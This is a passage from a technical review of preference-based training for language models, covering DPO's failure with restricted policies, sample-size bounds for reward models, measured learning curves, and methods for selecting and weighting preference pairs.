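In the second row, labelers correctly prefer E to G 73% of the time, and DPO matches that rate exactly by setting θ to 1. This makes the best response the least likely and leaves the policy worse than before training. Neither scarce data nor poor coverage causes this, since the labels are unlimited and the reference policy produces all three responses equally often. The example goes further than the earlier comparison by Shi and colleagues by showing that DPO with too small a policy class can do worse than no training.

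Gopalan and colleagues fix this with AuxDPO, which adds a separate correction to each response's score during training and discards the corrections afterwards. To keep the corrections from replacing what the policy should learn, AuxDPO doesn't let them change the direction in which reward maximisation would first move the policy. In the example, E and F must therefore receive the same correction. The scores can then match all three rewards, and θ is −0.5 whichever pairs dominate. The theorem guarantees that AuxDPO approaches the two-stage solution when β is large. At β = 1 it moves in the right direction but only half as far as that solution.

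Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25% to 27% with DPO, 32% with IPO and 39% with AuxDPO. It is uncertain whether restricted policies explain that difference. In the three-response example, the policy has too few adjustable numbers to match the preferences in its own training data. A language model has far more weights than training pairs, as they note, so it can usually fit every training pair. Any restriction would have to affect how the model extends those preferences to new responses, which the example doesn't cover.

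## How the bounds compare with measured learning curves

An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model turns a text into 4,096 numbers before its final layer, so a linear reward on top of it has d = 4,096 weights. Suppose no reward gap exceeds R = 2 and a developer wants a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in those gaps. With the unknown constant in Zhu and colleagues' bound set to 1 and the small log(1/δ) term dropped, the number of pairs is

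n = d / (γ² × 0.1²) = 4,096 × 90.7 / 0.01 ≈ 37 million

where γ is the factor that shrinks exponentially with R. Other choices of R and of the target error change the answer enormously.

| Largest gap R | Pairs for an error of 0.1 | Pairs for an error of 0.5 | Pairs for an error of 0.5, large-sample formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 million | 262,000 | 66,000 |
| 1 | 10.6 million | 424,000 | 83,000 |
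| 2 | 37 million | 1.5 million | 156,000 |
| 5 | 9.3 billion | 371 million | 2.5 million |

The last column uses d/(γn), the large-sample limit on the squared error. Developers rarely know R or the error they can tolerate, and the table's estimates range from 66,000 to 9.3 billion pairs, so they can't use it to set a labelling budget.

### The datasets developers use

Public datasets for DPO usually hold tens or hundreds of thousands of pairs. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) describes DPO runs of 1,000 steps with 128 pairs per step, or 128,000 pairs per run. The instruction-following models in *Olmo 3* (2025) drew on a pool of 259,922 prompts.

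Some reward models use far more pairs. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) built 15 million pairs from votes on the StackExchange forums. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million public pairs and trained on the 26 million that passed its checks.

The next table shows the error that would be guaranteed at each dataset size if d were 4,096 and R were 2 in every case. Where only the number of prompts is known, the calculation uses one pair per prompt.

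| Dataset | Pairs | Error guaranteed by the bound | Large-sample limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 2.5 | 0.81 |
| *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* | 128,000 | 1.7 | 0.55 |
| *Olmo 3* | 260,000 | 1.2 | 0.39 |
| *WorldPM* | 15 million | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 26 million | 0.12 | 0.04 |

A model that gives every response the same score needs no labels, and its error is at most 2 because no gap exceeds 2. With fewer than about 93,000 pairs, the bound doesn't guarantee a trained model any smaller error than that. Yet training on UltraFeedback improves models.

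### Measured curves

An early learning curve comes from Anthropic. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) gives a rough fit for the accuracy of a reward model with P parameters trained on D comparisons about helpfulness:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P/10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D/80,000)

If the logarithms are natural, each doubling of the data adds about one percentage point. If the shortfall were instead proportional to 1/√n, each fourfold increase in data would add half as much as the one before. The logarithmic formula must eventually fail, because noisy labels cap accuracy well below 100%. It also didn't hold for a dataset of summaries, where the curves changed abruptly between models of 200 million and 13 billion parameters.

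In *WorldPM*, the shape of the curve depended on the test. Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on preference pairs from forum votes. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, such as fluent but irrelevant ones, the loss fell as a power of the number of pairs for every model size. On tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, the 72-billion-parameter model improved steadily, while the smallest model didn't improve on any. On tests of subjective preference, the loss soon stopped falling and sometimes rose. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the judges in these tests have different preferences, for example about answer length, and more forum votes can't remove such a difference.

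The most direct test of how policy quality grows with data is in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026). They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the labeler and trained much smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its labels. They then used each smaller model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts. For each dataset size, they recorded the highest true reward reached across the different numbers of responses. The gain closely followed a + b√(log M), where M is the number of pairs.

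A theorem led them to that formula. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. If rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of m responses lies on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so even a perfect ranking of everything in the dataset yields a gain of at most

σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM))

where p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. Raising pM from 1,000 to 1 million lifts this ceiling only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. A limit on the KL divergence from the starting policy imposes a second ceiling, σ√(2 · KL), so extra data stop helping once that one is lower.

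The theorem assumes that responses share no features, so any response outside the dataset counts as average. Every test response in the experiment was outside the dataset, so the theorem can't literally explain the curve.

Aouad and colleagues compared their formula with growth proportional to log M, √M and M. They did not compare it with a ceiling minus b/√M, the form that the statistical bounds suggest, which differs from their formula in how early the improvement comes.

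| Pairs | Share of the total improvement if gain follows √(log M) | Share if the shortfall follows 1/√M |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0% | 0% |
| 2,400 | 26% | 52% |
| 9,600 | 49% | 79% |
| 38,400 | 70% | 92% |
| 300,000 | 100% | 100% |

For the 0.6-billion-parameter reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation. Given that fit and how similar the √(log M) and 1/√M curves are over this range, 1/√M could explain at most about 94%, so the measured gains came more slowly than the predicted rate. For the 4-billion-parameter model, 1/√M could explain up to about 97% and √(log M) explained 97.2%, so the reported results can't show which form fits better. They also can't show whether √(log M) or log M fits better for the smallest model.

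The experiment breaks the theorems' assumptions, so the slow growth doesn't refute them. The theorems hold the features fixed, but Aouad and colleagues trained the whole network. The theorems also treat pairs as independent draws, but each prompt supplied 300 pairs, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. Much of the growth may come from seeing more prompts. The curve kept its shape when the labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, which reversed a third of them; √(log M) still explained about 95% of the variation.

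For DPO, more pairs can make the policy worse. In *Olmo 3*, scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, then stalled or fell, while scores on a mathematics competition were still rising. The team therefore tuned the dataset size by trial, as they would a learning rate. A bound that shrinks with n can't predict a peak, but the peak doesn't contradict the bound, because each extra pair also means more training, which moves the policy further from its reference.

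### Why fewer labels can be enough

Part of the gap between 37 million and 60,000 comes from an easier goal. Accepting an error of 0.5 instead of 0.1 divides the number of comparisons required by 25, and many uses need only the right order.

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran DPO on pairs of solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% regardless of which solutions were correct, even when the preferred solution was wrong and the dispreferred one right. Some of the improvement therefore didn't depend on learning which answers were correct, so a rising benchmark score is weak evidence that a model has learned a reward accurately.

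Another part of the gap comes from looseness in the proof. Replacing γ² with γ, as the large-sample theory allows, cuts the calculated number of comparisons from 37 million to 3.9 million. If the compared responses are all about equally good, it falls to 1.6 million. This explanation is based on mathematics, not experiments, and applies only when n is large and the model is correct.

Good pretrained features also help, which the bound doesn't capture. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of four sizes on the same 26 million pairs. The average score over seven benchmarks rose from 70.9 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 79.3 for the 8-billion-parameter one. The larger model has four times as many final features, so under the bound it needs four times as many labels for the same error. It still scored higher, presumably because a linear reward works better with its features.

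Wang and colleagues tested a different head start, training first on the 15 million forum pairs and then fine-tuning on smaller datasets. The table gives five of their 22 tests for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 7,000 pairs after forum training | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard (open-ended questions) | 65.9 | 70.3 | 67.9 | 72.4 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 70.7 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 76.6 |
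| OffsetBias (flawed answers) | 78.9 | 86.6 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
| PPE, human preference | 63.3 | 64.9 | 63.2 | 66.2 |
| PPE, following instructions | 58.8 | 57.3 | 57.4 | 62.1 |

With 7,000 pairs, forum training improved 19 of the 22 results, and in the first four rows it helped more than switching to the 100,000-pair dataset. The three datasets also differ in quality, so the columns don't form a clean learning curve. Forum training itself used 15 million comparisons, though forum users had supplied them for free.

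There is also indirect evidence that a reward might depend on far fewer than 4,096 directions. The sparse reward models of Yao and colleagues, covered earlier, did somewhat better than ordinary ones, though this doesn't show how many features labelers use. In *WorldPM*, models learned very early to prefer longer answers. They soon got 82% of pairs right when voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% when voters had preferred the shorter one. Accuracy on the pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer then grew with the logarithm of the amount of data. Models may get most of their early gains from a few easy features and need millions of pairs to learn the rest.

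### Which pairs to keep

Adding labels helps little if many of them are wrong. In an early version of the Skywork project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. After training on about 290,000 checked pairs, an 8-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Much of the gain came from careful labelling. Pairs that annotators checked by reading alone raised the average score from 71.0 to 71.4, while pairs checked with search engines, other models and written guidelines raised it to 74.2. Liu and colleagues also improved results by reversing the labels on pairs they had discarded, which suggests that many of those labels were backwards.

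For DPO, several teams have found that pairs with a clear difference in quality work best. The Olmo team first used better models to write the responses, but the average score, 55.4, was no higher than with the older dataset. Always including responses from weak models raised it to 56.3, and choosing the worst response as the dispreferred one raised it to 57.4. Lee and colleagues had a language model rate reasoning quality and found that training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences matched or beat training on all 16,500.

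A random subset of equal size is the fairest comparison for such methods. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, made it with a rule that scores each pair by

|reward model's gap| − |policy's current learned margin|

A high score means that the responses differ clearly in quality but the policy doesn't yet distinguish them. The absolute values guard against bad labels. In one pair, the reward model wrongly favoured one answer by 6.2 while the policy favoured the other by 5.5. The pair scores 0.7 with absolute values, but would score 11.7, far above average, without them. Training on the top 40% of pairs beat training on a random 40% by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 for the two models tested. In a separate experiment, 30,000 selected pairs beat the full 60,000 from UltraFeedback, but the selection included newly generated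 prompts, so it wasn't a subset of the 60,000.

These results seem to conflict with the Fisher information, which is highest when two responses are equally good. But that calculation assumes Bradley-Terry noise and that the goal is to estimate the gap in quality between the responses. When a model's scores determine the labels, a close pair may get the same wrong label every time. Pairs of nearly identical responses can also harm DPO training, as in the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues.

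Choosing pairs after scoring them saves training time, but it saves labels only if the scoring needs few labels itself. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) tests that case by using a reward model to pick the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance, a measure of how much the model's predicted preferences vary between pairs of responses. DPO on the existing labels for those prompts scored 34.3, 37.0 and 30.3 on three measures, compared with 32.5, 36.4 and 28.8 with all the labels. By contrast, *AIR* (2025) reports better DPO results on instructions whose responses received similar scores. The two papers measure variance differently, so both findings could hold, but neither yet gives a general rule for choosing prompts.

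### Recording how strong a preference is

*ResponseRank* infers the strength of a preference from how quickly the labeler answered, since fast answers tend to reflect strong preferences. It sorts each labeler's comparisons by speed and fits the reward gaps to that order with a Plackett-Luce model. It also adds an item with a fixed score of 0 to the bottom of each ranking, which pushes every preferred response above its rival. In simulations, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data to match an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit. This advantage came from the timing information, since shuffling the response times removed it. However, the simulated response times were designed to depend on the reward gap, and real ones may depend on it less reliably.

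A developer can also ask directly how strong a preference is. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses labels marking which of two preferences is stronger. Its version of the DPO loss requires the stronger pair's margin to exceed the weaker pair's. With strength labels derived from UltraFeedback's scores, one variant made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model about 8 points more accurate on new pairs than the best alternative did. Another variant led to better responses but lower accuracy. When a language model supplied the strength labels, response quality improved but accuracy did not.

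By default the method uses two strength labels for every preference pair, so a fair test of whether it saves effort would compare it with DPO trained on more ordinary pairs.

### More prompts or more responses per prompt

A developer with a fixed amount of annotation must choose between many prompts with short rankings and fewer prompts with long ones. *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024) describes this trade-off. As described earlier, Gupta and colleagues favoured more responses per prompt, but their method used a score for every response.

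Wen and colleagues varied the number of responses per prompt in test sets for reward models while holding the number of pairwise comparisons fixed. More responses made the test a better predictor of results with best-of-N sampling, though the benefit faded quickly when the budget was small. The benefit was not significant for policies trained with PPO. These results are only weak evidence about what to collect for training, because a good test set isn't necessarily a good training set.

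The design effect from the previous section is a reason to prefer more prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that errors in labels on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.01. The 300,000 pairs that Aouad and colleagues spread over 1,000 prompts would then be worth about 75,000 independent ones. Spread over 100,000 prompts, they would be worth about 294,000. This calculation leaves out the work of finding and reading new prompts. Aouad and colleagues kept the number of pairs per prompt constant, so their curves don't measure this effect.
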